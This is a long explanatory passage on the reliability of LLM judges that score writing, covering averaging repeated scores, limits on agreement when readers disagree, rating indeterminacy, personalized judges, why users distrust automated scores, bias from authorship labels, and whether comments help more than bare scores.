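Second story: 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.50 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.7

If the judge then prefers the first story in a direct comparison, that choice is consistent with its probabilities. The two scores looked equal only because they were rounded.

TrustJudge calculates this kind of average from scores out of 100, then converts it to the original scale. When comparing two stories, it adds each story's probabilities from both orders. If the judge gives story A a 70% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, with the rest going to story B, the usual method records a tie because the two verdicts conflict. TrustJudge ranks A higher because its total is 110 to B's 90.

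With these changes, GPT-4o's score-comparison inconsistencies fell from 28% to 23% of pairs, and its transitivity inconsistencies fell from 24% to 6% of groups of five. Its accuracy improved much less, from 78.7% to 81.5% agreement with the reference preferences. Girrbach and colleagues found that scores based on probabilities improved average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points. Some companies don't share their models' probabilities, but a developer can estimate the weighted average by running the judge many times and averaging its scores.

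### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging works when errors go in different directions. If one score has a reliability of r, the average of k independent scores should have this reliability:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. A single score had a reliability of 0.748. The average of five scores had a reliability of 0.937, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

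Averaging can also work better than turning off random sampling, which makes a judge repeat one answer that may be wrong. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models check whether summaries matched their source articles. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy was 59.1% on a typical run, 61.4% by majority vote over three runs, and 58.4% with random sampling turned off. The other two models showed the same pattern, with gains of one to three points from voting.

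A developer ranking models can average scores over hundreds of prompts, so random errors matter less. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same models at the top in all ten of Ayyagari's runs. Models with close scores can still change places, though. When Yorke ran the same test three times, one model came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. A writer with only one story can instead average repeated scores of it.

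Developers can reduce order effects by averaging results from both orders, and wording effects by averaging across several equivalent prompts. But averaging can't remove errors that recur every time, such as leniency or a misunderstanding of the scale. It also can't make different judges agree. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard.

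A model can give an answer the same score almost every time and still agree poorly with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models running on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed very closely with each other. Llama gave the same score all three times in 97.3% of cases, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.275 overall and 0.156 on writing. Qwen gave the same score all three times in 92.3% of cases, and its correlation on writing was 0.132.

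The writing result comes from only 60 answers, so Llama's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. The answers were also short and came from a very small version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so they are weak evidence of how these judges would assess a full story. But across all 300 answers, Llama's scores averaged 23 points higher than people's, and more runs would have produced almost exactly the same scores.

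## What is a correct judgment when people's tastes differ?

In Tiwari's study, the judges were almost certainly at fault, because the scores of any two of the nine people correlated at about 0.94 or higher. Readers of fiction seldom agree that closely, and when they don't, a judge can differ from a reader without being wrong.

### Why readers disagree

Suppose most readers give the ending of the garage story a 4 out of 5, but three give it a 2. One of them skipped the scene about the unpaid loan, so the ending made no sense to her. Another thought the rubric's word "satisfying" meant the sisters should make up, while most readers took it to mean the ending should follow from the earlier scenes. The third read the story carefully and understood the rubric, but finds quiet endings dull.

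Only the reader who dislikes quiet endings has different taste. The reader who skipped a scene made an error, and would probably change her score after reading that scene. A clearer rubric would settle the disagreement over what "satisfying" means.

The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways a question can be unclear. A question is ambiguous if it gives too little context to show what the asker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined idea, such as "stereotype". For example, "Is this story suitable?" is ambiguous until the judge knows about the memorial. "Is this story original?" is vague even with that context, because "original" is poorly defined.

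Scores alone rarely show why people disagree. Some disagreements are mistakes, like the wrong button presses that Christodoulou found. Others may come from unclear categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, and used Llama 3.3 70B to label what became of the disputed claim. The model agreed with one expert (kappa 0.52) about as well as a second expert did (0.54). The researchers suspect that much of the difficulty lay in the fine distinctions between labels. If so, a better judge would help little until the labels were defined more clearly.

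### How high can agreement go?

Suppose three readers compare pairs of stories and split two to one on every pair. A judge that always predicts the majority's choice agrees with two of the three readers each time, or 67%, and no judge that picks one winner per pair can do better. If researchers compare the same verdicts with the majority vote instead, the judge scores 100%.

This judge also agrees with the readers more than they agree with each other. Three readers make three possible couples, and only one couple agrees on each pair of stories, so two different readers agree just 33% of the time. For a large readership in which a share p prefers the more popular story, the formulas are:

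best possible agreement between a judge and a random reader = p

agreement between two random readers = p² + (1 − p)²

If 80% of readers prefer the same one of two stories, a judge that picks that story agrees with a random reader 80% of the time, while two random readers agree with each other 68% of the time.

Researchers often treat the rate at which people agree with each other as the upper limit on how often a judge can agree with them, but a judge can exceed that rate just by predicting the majority. On MT-Bench, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Given that 81%, the best possible judge could reach 89% if people split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, but only 81% if they agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. GPT-4 may therefore have been close to the limit, but its four-point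 lead doesn't show that it had better judgment than people.

A judge can avoid this limit by predicting what share of readers will prefer each story instead of picking a winner. If it predicts that two thirds will prefer the first story, and two thirds do, the prediction is exactly right.

Average agreement also doesn't show which readers a judge disagrees with. When the three readers split two to one and the judge always sides with the majority, its average agreement is 67%, whoever is in the minority. If the readers take equal turns in the minority, the judge agrees with each of them 67% of the time. If the same reader is always in the minority, the judge never agrees with her and always agrees with the other two.

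### An exam with a gap in its rules

Experts often disagree too. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two independent committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, cite this experiment and report a case in which they could trace the disagreement to its source.

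Three examiners with Thai Bar Council training and 26 LLM judges, including Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, marked the same 15 exam answers out of 10. All had the question, the official marking rules and a model answer. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. On 12 of the answers, alpha was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among three leading LLM judges, so agreement within the two groups was about equal.

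On the other three answers, one examiner gave scores of 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. The candidates had reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but hadn't cited the section of the law it depended on. The rules give a correct conclusion 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good, but they don't cover a missing citation.

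The three leading judges noticed the missing section every time and named it in their explanations. Like the examiners, they had to decide how much the omission mattered. Of the 26 judges, 22 gave these answers an average of 5 or more, three averaged between 3 and 5, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.3. None consistently scored in the strict examiner's range, and the lenient group included models of every size and price. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the judges reproduced the majority's reading of the rules but not the minority's.

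The judges' scores leaned towards those of the lenient examiners but were lower. The three leading judges averaged about 6 on the disputed answers, compared with 6.9 for the two lenient examiners and 5.1 for all three examiners together. Three examiners are also too few to show which reading most of the profession would choose.

Still, the study shows a problem with choosing a judge by its agreement with a panel. A judge that shared the strict examiner's view would agree less with the panel's average, so a developer would probably reject it. The remaining judges would agree closely with each other, which could look like better marking. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for the three leading judges and 0.36 for the examiners, but nearly all of that gap came from the three disputed answers. The Bar Council could settle such disputes with a rule about missing citations, whichever view it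 took.

### When one rater would accept two answers

Raters disagree with each other, and even one careful rater may consider several answers correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this second problem rating indeterminacy. Most tests of judges require each rater to pick one answer, but Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable.

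The difference matters even for a yes-or-no question. Suppose raters must say whether each of two online comments is toxic:

| | First comment | Second comment |
|---|---|---|
| Find only "toxic" reasonable | 20% | 35% |
| Find only "not toxic" reasonable | 50% | 65% |
| Find both reasonable | 30% | 0% |
| Choose "toxic" if they must pick one | 35% | 35% |
| Mark "toxic" if they can mark both | 50% | 35% |

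If raters who find both answers reasonable for the first comment split evenly when forced to choose, the two comments look identical. A moderator who wants to remove anything that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should remove only the first comment, but can't tell that from the forced answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can be used to identify what raters find acceptable only if the instructions specify how to handle doubtful cases.

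Without this information, a test can underrate a good judge. A judge might accept the same answers as people do, but always pick "not toxic" when both answers are reasonable. Over many runs, it would call the first comment toxic 20% of the time, compared with 35% of people. The usual test would count this as disagreement about toxicity, although the judge differs from people only in how it breaks ties. Another judge might match people's answers when forced to pick one, but differ from them on which answers are reasonable.

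Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial judges on 11 tasks, including rating toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They measured how well each judge reproduced people's decisions about which outputs to block, or their estimates of how common a quality was. Judges chosen by the usual method did up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing all acceptable answers. In the toxicity task, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last, but Mistral Small came first when all acceptable answers counted.

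That reversal depends on how often people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share because the existing datasets contained only forced answers. Claude was the best judge if the share was zero, but Mistral Small was better once it reached 30%. The researchers could measure the share directly for the judges, and it was 32% for Claude, 44% for Mistral Small and between 4% and 11% for three others. A share of 30% is therefore plausible for people, but the study didn't measure it. Even raising the assumed share from 0 to 5% doubled the estimated number of toxic outputs.

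In the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data. Developers can also add a "maybe" or "tie" option and explain when to use it. The method doesn't yet cover scores on a continuous scale, and marking several answers may take raters more effort.

The same problem can arise with stories. A reader who would be happy with either of two endings but has to choose one may pick almost at random. A benchmark that records only one winner per pair counts that choice as a preference, and a judge loses marks for picking the other ending.

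### Pictures, job applications and jokes

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge of work from tasks that leave increasing room for taste. Participants worked with a chatbot to copy a target image, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms. For the letters CRTW, "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" was part of a high-scoring entry and "Cat Rabbit Turtle Watermelon" was part of a low-scoring one.

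Three people from the researchers' lab scored 54 entries for each task. GPT-5's scores correlated with their average scores at 0.575 for images, 0.171 for job messages and 0.156 for acronyms. Its average correlation across the three tasks was 0.301, almost the same as the average correlation between two people, 0.298. Morabito and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

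The comparison is too kind to the judge because an average of three people contains less noise than one person's scores. If two people correlate at r, another person of the same kind should correlate with the average of three at about:

r × √(3 / (1 + 2r))

For job messages, r is 0.280, so the expected correlation is 0.280 × √(3 / 1.56) = 0.39. The results for all three tasks are:

| Task | Between two people | Expected between another person and the average of three | GPT-5 and the average of three |
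|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Job messages | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

By this estimate, GPT-5 did slightly better than another person would have done on images, but only about half as well on the two writing tasks. Differences in taste explain why even people's correlations were low, but they don't fully explain why GPT-5's were lower on writing. With only 54 entries per task, each of its writing correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so the shortfall may be partly chance. GPT-5 also had the job advertisement when it scored the messages, while people saw only the messages.

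In another part of the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether participants' messages to the chatbot were commands or attempts to collaborate. It agreed with human labels less (a kappa of 0.27) than three people agreed with each other (0.51 on a similar measure).

### When experts and other readers disagree

Sometimes whole groups of readers disagree with each other. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Nearly all the writers had studied or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing. The writers and 131 members of the public then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

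When the models had only a prompt to work from, the experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. The other readers consistently preferred the AI passages. As with the magazine poems, a judge that matched the experts would often disagree with the public.

The two groups seem to have looked for different things. The public mostly praised writing that flowed well, had a clear structure and was easy to follow. The experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Neither preference is an error. A publisher of light holiday reading might reasonably want a judge with the public's taste, while a literary magazine would probably want one closer to the experts'.

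After the researchers trained models on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time, so they weren't simply favoring human writing. A judge that had learned from the earlier comparisons to pick whatever looked human would now disagree with the experts more often than it agreed. The experts had written the human passages themselves, and most had similar training, so other editors or critics might choose differently.

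In later interviews, 21 of the writers discussed having preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own criteria for good writing. A person's stated standards can therefore change, so a judge that matches them now may not match them later.

### Can a judge learn one person's taste?

On a personal task, only one person's judgment counts. Suppose the writer of the garage story wants a version that won't upset her aunt, while her sister wants one that mentions the family quarrel. A judge that sees only the story must give both women the same score, which can't be right for both if they want opposite things.

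This argument rules out a general score for personal tasks, but a judge could still predict what one person would choose. It would need to know something about that person. The standard for a correct prediction would be clear, because the person can say whether it was right.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested this idea in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*. They gave judges a persona, a short description of a user, and asked which answer that user would prefer. The judges' agreement with people's real preferences was low and inconsistent. The researchers attribute this to the personas, which were often too simple to predict much. A judge couldn't predict from the persona "45-year-old nurse", for instance, whether the writer wants the quarrel in her story.

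Results improved when the judges reported how certain they were. On questions with two options, agreement rose above 80% when the judges reported high certainty. In those cases, they also predicted the user's preferences better than other people did.

Stating uncertainty can be useful even when it doesn't improve any prediction. Suppose a judge makes 100 predictions and gets 67 right. It marks 40 of them as certain and gets 34 of those right (85%), but it gets only 33 of the other 60 right (55%). The marks don't change the total, but they let the writer know which 60 choices to make herself.

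A judge may also be highly certain mainly in cases where almost everyone would choose the same answer. It could then be right 80% of the time without using any information about the user's taste. Researchers can test for this by running the same judge without the persona and checking whether its accuracy falls.

A person's past choices may reveal more about their taste than a short description does. In *Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2024), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small model called PerSE to predict a reviewer's opinion of a new story from their earlier reviews. Its Kendall correlation with the reviewers' real scores was 15.8% higher than GPT-4's. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is stronger evidence that past reviews contain useful information than that a small specialised model would still outperform newer general models.

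A developer could also fit JudgeProfile's attribute weights to one person's choices. But Cao and colleagues used hundreds of labelled pairs, and few people would compare that many stories to get help with a single story.

People aren't perfectly consistent, which limits how well any judge can predict their choices. Suppose that each time a writer compares two versions, she has a 90% chance of choosing the one she usually prefers. She would agree with her own earlier choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the best possible judge would predict her choice correctly 90% of the time. Unless researchers ask her twice, they can't tell whether a judge misunderstood her taste or she changed her mind.

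Past choices are most useful for predicting stable tastes, such as a dislike of tidy endings, and much less useful in a new situation. Even a complete record of the writer's favourite stories might not mention the aunt, so the judge would have to ask about the audience or the writer would have to explain. If the judge then predicts that the writer will prefer the version without the quarrel, she can read both versions and decide whether the prediction was right.

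## Why do users distrust automated scores?

Users see a score for their own work, or a screen of scores for a product, and must decide whether to act on it, usually without seeing the judge's agreement rate or reliability coefficient. Most of the evidence on how they decide comes from developers who test AI products. One classroom study covers students and teachers, and older experiments cover members of the public using simpler algorithms. None of these studies examined whether fiction writers trust automated scores of their own stories, so we can only infer conclusions about writers from the other groups.

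### Scores that change when the work doesn't

CyberScholar is an AI writing tool for schools that comments on a student's draft and gives it a star rating on each criterion in the teacher's rubric. *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (Zheldibayeva, de Oliveira Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) followed 143 students and five teachers who used CyberScholar in five US schools. Most of the students who gave their views wanted to use it again, and all five teachers said they would recommend it.

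The complaints about inconsistent ratings all came from one school, where some students resubmitted an unchanged essay and got a different rating. One wrote that this "made me unsure of what score my paper should have actually gotten". Students at the other four schools didn't try this, so their satisfaction doesn't show that their ratings were steadier. The researchers didn't measure how often ratings changed, but the complaint is consistent with other studies that reran judges on the same work.

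Other students found the stars motivating, and one said she worked harder to earn more of them. One teacher said students treated the stars as feedback, whereas they saw a teacher's score on a draft as a grade that some were content to settle for. But another teacher said the stars distracted students from the comments.

Unstable ratings can also make students think they have improved when they haven't. Suppose an essay deserves three stars, but the tool gives it two, three or four equally often. A student who gets two stars and resubmits the same essay has a two in three chance of a higher rating. If she makes a few changes before resubmitting, she will probably credit them for the higher rating. The teachers did see progress in most students' writing, so the rise in scores wasn't all luck, but students couldn't tell how much of it was.

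### Flags that are nearly always wrong

Developers may lose trust in an LLM judge that raises too many false alarms. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to check samples of its products' output for faults such as unsafe advice, excessive praise or shallow explanations. Each judge looks for one fault and either passes a response or flags it for human analysts.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed a team of analysts. When a second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 failures recorded over six months, it confirmed only 6% of them. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time establishing that the judge had changed, not the product.

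The team then tested 21 judges, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,482 invented cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. To reduce the false alarms, the team chose a model for each judge and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted. They also had most of the judges check each response several times and flag it only if it failed every time. The revised judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct.

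The improvement is large, but the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. People checked all 88 of the later flags by hand, while fixed rules helped sort the earlier ones. The team also tuned the judges on the same cases it used to test them, and the softer rubrics let through some borderline responses that would have failed before. The new judges caught all 570 blatant failures in a separate test set, but Rohlfs and colleagues didn't measure how many moderate failures the judges miss.

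The original judges were wrong less often than the 0.6% suggests. Together they gave about 52,000 verdicts, and fewer than 8% of these were false alarms. Nearly all the flags were still wrong because real faults were so rare. Suppose 10,000 responses contain 10 faults, and a judge catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the good responses, which is about 100. The share of its flags that are correct is:

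10 / (10 + 100) = 9%

This judge is right about 99% of the responses, but most of its flags are wrong, so an analyst who reads only the flags would reasonably distrust them.

The worst-performing judges at MagicSchool assessed loosely defined qualities. The judge for shallow explanations flagged 55% of the test cases and the judge for AI-sounding prose flagged 44%, compared with 0.5% for the judge that looked for responses cut off in the middle. After the changes, the first two each flagged about 0.1% or less. Whether an explanation is shallow depends on the reader's standard, and the original judges applied a very different standard from the team's.

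### Criteria that change during grading

People sometimes disagree with an LLM judge because their standards have changed since they wrote its instructions. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this from a study in which nine developers tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. A model then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a short program or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these marks.

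The developers generally liked the tool, but they kept revising their criteria as they graded and sometimes changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria partly by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a developer had seen, so the developer could not have worked them out beforehand.

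For example, the writer of the garage story might ask a chatbot for ten endings and tell a judge that a good ending follows from the earlier scenes. The sixth ending does this but also spells out the moral, and she realises that she hates that. She adds a criterion against it and lowers her grade for the second ending, which has the same fault. The judge has correctly applied her original instructions, so its scores for both endings now differ from hers. If she doesn't notice that her standard has changed, she may conclude that the judge is unreliable.

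Writing criteria too early can also waste effort on faults that never occur. *Case Study* (Husain, 2026) describes a team building a lesson planner for Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit. The team wrote its rubric before studying the planner's errors. Most of the criteria described failures that never appeared, so the team had labelled data it didn't need.

Developers want control over a judge's criteria. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight data scientists and engineers as they tried EvaluLLM, a prototype from IBM. All eight had experience evaluating models but were not writing experts. Their task was to set up a judge to find the best model for writing news headlines. One participant struggled with having to give criteria before seeing any headlines. Another said it could be hard to work out "what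 it means for a title to be good".

The participants wanted templates they could adapt, several rounds of revision, and results for each criterion instead of one overall win rate. They also wanted to see immediately how often the judge agreed with them. These requests suggest that they were willing to use a judge if they could check and correct it. The study had eight participants from one company, so it shows what some users want but is weak evidence of how common these wishes are. It also didn't test whether the features would lead users to trust the right verdicts.

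### Scores that don't show what to change

A correct score can still be of little use. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 people who build products with language models, in fields including healthcare, law and education. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One said a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to act on without knowing what caused it.

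Another team measured groundedness, which is how well the customer's documents support a chatbot's answers. The team chose it partly because it was the option colleagues rejected least. When one member asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

When a chatbot gives a poor answer, the cause may be the wording of its instructions, the documents it retrieved, the model itself, or some combination. Simple user ratings also leave the problem unclear. One interviewee, who worked on AI for legal research, said that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of several specific errors the user found.

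Feedback in words can also leave developers unsure what to fix. A young Black woman who tested one team's chatbot said it was patronising. The team accepted this, but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the whole structure of the conversation.

Only three of the 19 interviewees used LLM judges, so most of these frustrations concern evaluation in general. A fourth had considered LLM judges but rejected them as a "black box" because he couldn't trace how they reached a verdict. Users who can't act on a score don't necessarily think it is wrong. But if they keep getting scores they can't use, they have little reason to pay attention to the next one, and an observer may mistake this for distrust.

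### Is distrust only prejudice?

Some people avoid algorithms even when the algorithms perform better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had 361 people act as admissions officers and predict how well business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. They then chose whether their pay for ten more predictions would depend on their own accuracy or the model's.

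The model predicted the true results better than people did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. But participants who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform them. Their average confidence in the model was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who hadn't seen its predictions. Seeing their own mistakes barely affected their confidence in themselves. The same pattern appeared when people predicted how US states ranked for airline passengers, even though people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

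Users seem to distrust automated scores partly because they have no control over them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) describes an experiment in which 288 people predicted students' percentile rankings on a maths test. Participants could use a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. They changed the predictions by less than five percentiles on average, and people who were allowed to make changes were more accurate than those who weren't. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model.

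This complicates the case for giving users control over an LLM judge. If a writer tells the judge to penalise endings that spell out the moral, its verdicts should get closer to hers. But the experiments suggest that she might trust it more after any change, even one that makes no difference. A developer can check whether the change brought the judge closer to her views by comparing its verdicts with hers on new endings, before and after the change.

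*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less when a task seems to depend on opinion or intuition. In one of the experiments, described in *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), online advertisements offered financial or dating advice from either a person or an algorithm. People clicked on financial advice about equally often from either source, but clicked on dating advice much less often when it came from an algorithm. Clicks show interest more than trust, although the researchers found a similar pattern in other experiments.

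This wariness may be partly justified, because LLM judges tend to agree less with people on tasks with no correct answer. But Castelo and colleagues changed people's reliance on an algorithm without changing the algorithm or the task. Participants predicted the future value of a stock index. When the researchers described share prices as driven by feelings and intuition, people relied on the algorithm less than when the description stressed numerical indicators. The difference disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. Similarly, according to a 2020 summary from Boston University, more people clicked on an ad for an algorithm's dating advice when the ad said that objective data was the best way to choose a partner. None of these descriptions made the algorithms more accurate, so better performance can't explain the changes in trust.

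Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often favour algorithms over human judgment, though they note earlier findings that people relied on friends over algorithms when choosing books, films and jokes. All these experiments took place before chatbots became common, and most involved statistical models or unnamed algorithms, so attitudes to LLM judges today may be different.

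### When losing trust is reasonable

In the first two sets of experiments, forecasts could be checked against actual results, so the researchers could show that people lost money by avoiding the better forecaster. A story has no true percentile to check a score against, so if a writer ignores a judge's 7 out of 10, nobody can show that this made her worse off. The judges were also only a little better than guessing on several sets of stories.

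Giving up on a judge after one mistake can also be rational when the user knows little about it. Suppose the writer thinks that an unfamiliar judge is equally likely to be steady, changing its score on 5% of resubmissions, or erratic, changing it on 50%. She resubmits the garage story without altering a word and gets a different score. The probability that the judge is steady falls from 50% to:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 9%

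The students who resubmitted their essays were in a similar position, because they had no record of how the tool had performed on other essays and had just seen its scores contradict each other. The people predicting business students' success had much better evidence of the model's accuracy. Many had seen it outperform them over 15 predictions, but they still chose to rely on their own judgment.

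One way to tell whether distrust tracks real errors is to see what changes it. MagicSchool's analysts had good reason to ignore flags when 0.6% were right, and less reason once half were. If they had kept ignoring them, it would have been out of habit. Similarly, if users trust the same judge more because a company describes it as more objective or more human, their increased trust doesn't reflect any change in its accuracy.

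### What an "AI" label does to a text

Readers also treat writing differently when they think a machine produced it. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a small incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. The researchers then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better matched a given style, such as a dream or a sonnet. Some saw no information about the authors, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. This is how often they chose the AI version:

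| | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Difference between swapped and correct labels | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI versions. With labels, how often they chose the AI version depended on whether the labels were correct or swapped. This looks like prejudice, since the task was to match a style and the author's identity should have been irrelevant.

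The AI judges were much more biased than the people. Rewording the labels had little effect on the AI judges, even when one version was labeled as the work of an "award-winning AI". In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the labels still shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

People who mark down AI prose might also dismiss AI criticism, but the study didn't test this, because its labels only described who wrote each passage. The study does give writers another good reason to distrust an AI judge, because its score for a story may depend on who the prompt says wrote it.

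### Too much trust

Users can also trust a judge too much. Shankar and colleagues recall a paper by MIT researchers claiming that GPT-4 could ace the university's exam in electrical engineering and computer science. Other researchers debunked it within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers. The MIT researchers were not naive users, but they had accepted a judge's marks without enough checking.

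Developers' measures can encourage this, especially the raw agreement rates that Norman and colleagues criticise as inflated. A single number is also easy to pass on to people who don't understand it. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees reported an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, because colleagues could follow one number even if they didn't know what F1 was.

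Missed faults are harder to notice than false alarms. Before the changes at MagicSchool, the judge of mathematical errors flagged only 0.3% of the general test cases, so analysts had little to complain about. But it also missed 27% of the blatant mathematical errors in the separate test set, and analysts who read only flagged responses would never have seen those. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which people's impressions of equally accurate AI systems differed greatly depending on whether the errors were false alarms or misses. Users may therefore distrust a judge that raises false alarms but trust an equally accurate one that misses faults.

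In the CyberScholar study, Zheldibayeva and colleagues concluded that the star ratings sometimes gave students "misplaced confidence". One teacher feared that a strong student with three stars out of four would feel satisfied and skip the comments. Another described a student who didn't believe that his transitions were abrupt until the tool agreed with the teacher. He decided that if both had noticed the problem, it must be real. But the tool was applying the teacher's own rubric, so the two were likely to agree on some points anyway, and their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent opinions would have been.

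## Do people prefer suggestions to scores?

People who want to improve their work mostly seem to prefer comments they can act on to a bare score. When they want to choose between several pieces, or to know whether one is good enough, they often want a verdict. Both conclusions are partly inferred, because a limited search found no experiment in which the same people received a bare score for their own work, then suggestions without a score, and said which they preferred. The closest studies varied what came with a score or compared one kind of feedback with another.

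### One paragraph, three responses

Suppose the garage story contains this paragraph:

> Nell found the envelope behind the paint tins. Inside was the cheque she had sent to pay back the loan, still uncashed. A wave of sadness washed over her as she realised that he had forgiven her years ago. Out on the drive, her sister was sweeping.

A judge could give this passage a 6 out of 10. It could instead point out that the third sentence repeats what the uncashed cheque already shows, that the father forgave the debt. Or it could offer two revisions. One cuts the sentence, so that the paragraph goes straight from the cheque to the sister. The other replaces it with an action: "She put the envelope back and slid the tins in front of it."

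All three responses could come from the same low opinion of the third sentence, but some are more useful to the writer than others. She can't tell from the 6 what the judge disliked, so she can't decide whether she agrees. If the judge marks the sentence, she can reread the paragraph and ask whether the cheque makes the point by itself. She may decide that it doesn't, because she plans to read the story aloud at the memorial, where nobody can turn back a page. She then keeps the sentence, having spent about a minute on the question. The comment helped her notice that she had a choice, even though the judge's implied verdict was wrong for her purpose.

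The revisions give her more to accept or reject. Cutting the sentence leaves Nell's reaction open, while the new action changes the plot by having Nell hide the cheque from her sister.

Suggestions can therefore be useful even if many are bad, as long as the writer can tell which to ignore. Suppose a judge makes ten suggestions, and four would improve the story. A careful writer might accept three of the good ones and one of the bad. A writer who accepts eight of the ten more or less at random will make about three good changes and five bad ones.

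### Judgments attached to fragments

*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a direct comparison. Ten people who had worked on projects with language models each tried two versions of a tool for checking AI writing. One gave an overall explanation of each text's score on a criterion such as "horror atmosphere". The other, Evalet, picked out fragments of the text, described what each one did, rated it good or bad, and gave a short reason. For example, it marked down a line in an advert for glasses because the exclamations were an attempt to force an emotional response.

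Participants used one version on 100 short horror stories and the other on 100 adverts, all written by GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge, and both versions used the same underlying judgments. In 15 minutes, participants found an average of 3.4 problems with the judge's evaluations when they saw fragments and 2.3 when they saw overall explanations. One said he didn't trust the judge more, but could more easily check whether to trust it. When shown overall explanations, one participant moved on if a text scored 100% and the summary seemed sensible, while another ignored the explanations because he didn't trust them.

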